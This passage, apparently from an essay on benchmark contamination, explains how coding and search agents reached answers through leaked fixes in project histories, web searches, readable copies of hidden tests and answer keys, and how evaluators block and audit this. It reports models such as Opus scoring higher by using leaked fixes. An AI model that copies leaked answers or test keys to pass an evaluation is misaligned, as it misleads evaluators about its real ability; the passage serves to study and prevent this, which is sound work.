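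Luo and colleagues used one language model to judge each run, a second to challenge the verdict, and a third to settle disagreements. Two of the researchers also labelled 39 runs by hand as legitimate, violations or otherwise unearned. They agreed on 31, and the automated verdict was correct on all 31. The eight runs they disagreed about were probably the hardest, so this result probably overstates the verdict's accuracy across all runs. Even for clear cases, a perfect result on 31 runs is compatible with an error rate of about 10%.

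Jain gives no error rate for Cursor's auditor, so the 63% figure could be off by several points. The large drop after blocking still confirms that Opus was using leaked fixes.

Poolside describes using both methods in its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026). It found that all four coding benchmarks it used could leak solutions through histories or web searches. It removed the leaked histories and ran its two models on the corrected versions. An automated judge and people then looked for remaining cases of copying and found no significant amount.

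#### Closing one route may not be enough

Blocking can fail if the same answer is available somewhere else. In one of Luo and colleagues' case studies, a repair removed the fix from a project's history, and repeating the agent's original steps no longer worked. But a readable copy of the hidden tests remained elsewhere in the workspace, and one of seven new attempts found it.

In another case, three models had each downloaded a published description of the robot they were supposed to reconstruct, each from a different address. Blocking such addresses one by one might have gone on for a long time, so the researchers cut off access to the outside network. Afterwards, Fable 5 reconstructed the robot properly in one of three attempts, and the other two models failed all of theirs.

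An evaluator should therefore rerun the agent after closing a leak and audit the new transcripts. The rerun also shows whether the task is still solvable.

### When looking things up is part of the task

One could object that a sealed test penalises agents for working sensibly, since programmers search the web and read old changes every day. Finding the right fix among thousands of changes, checking that it applies and adapting it is useful work, and an agent that ignored a published fix and spent an hour rediscovering it would be a poor assistant.

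This is a good objection to calling all such behaviour cheating, particularly if nobody told the agent not to search, but the score is still a poor measure of debugging. People usually read a SWE-bench score as a prediction of how the agent will do on new bugs, and a new bug in a company's private code has no published fix to find. Opus 4.8's 73.0% is a better guide to its performance on such bugs than its 87.1%.

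A test should give the agent access to a source if the same kind of source would be available in the work that the score is meant to predict. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) notes that none of the benchmarks it surveyed enforces a closed network, although a web search can lead straight to the original fix for a vulnerability. The agent should find that fix if the test measures how quickly it can secure a company's outdated software, but the fix must be out of reach if the test measures whether it can repair a newly discovered flaw.

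Search agents need web access by definition, and Han and colleagues recommend testing them on questions designed for searching, such as BrowseComp's, rather than on exams like Humanity's Last Exam. Even on search questions, a copy of the answer key isn't a legitimate source, because real users' questions don't come with one. One option is to use BrowseComp-Plus, where agents search a fixed collection of documents instead of the open web.

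Blocking web access can make a test unrealistic in other ways, because some bug reports link to screenshots or discussions that a programmer would need. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) turns off web access to prevent leaks and acknowledges that this may hide such information from the agent. An evaluator could avoid much of this problem by saving the linked pages in advance and removing anything that reveals the fix.

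The same paper forbids agents to inspect a project's history. Where the software can't enforce the ban, the paper counts successful runs that broke the ban as failures. That seems too strict, since reading about earlier changes is a normal part of debugging. Removing only the history after the date of the bug lets the agent use everything a programmer would have had at the time.

When both kinds of work matter, the evaluator can publish an open score and a sealed score for the same tasks. These measure how well the agent does when somebody has already solved the problem and when nobody has, respectively.
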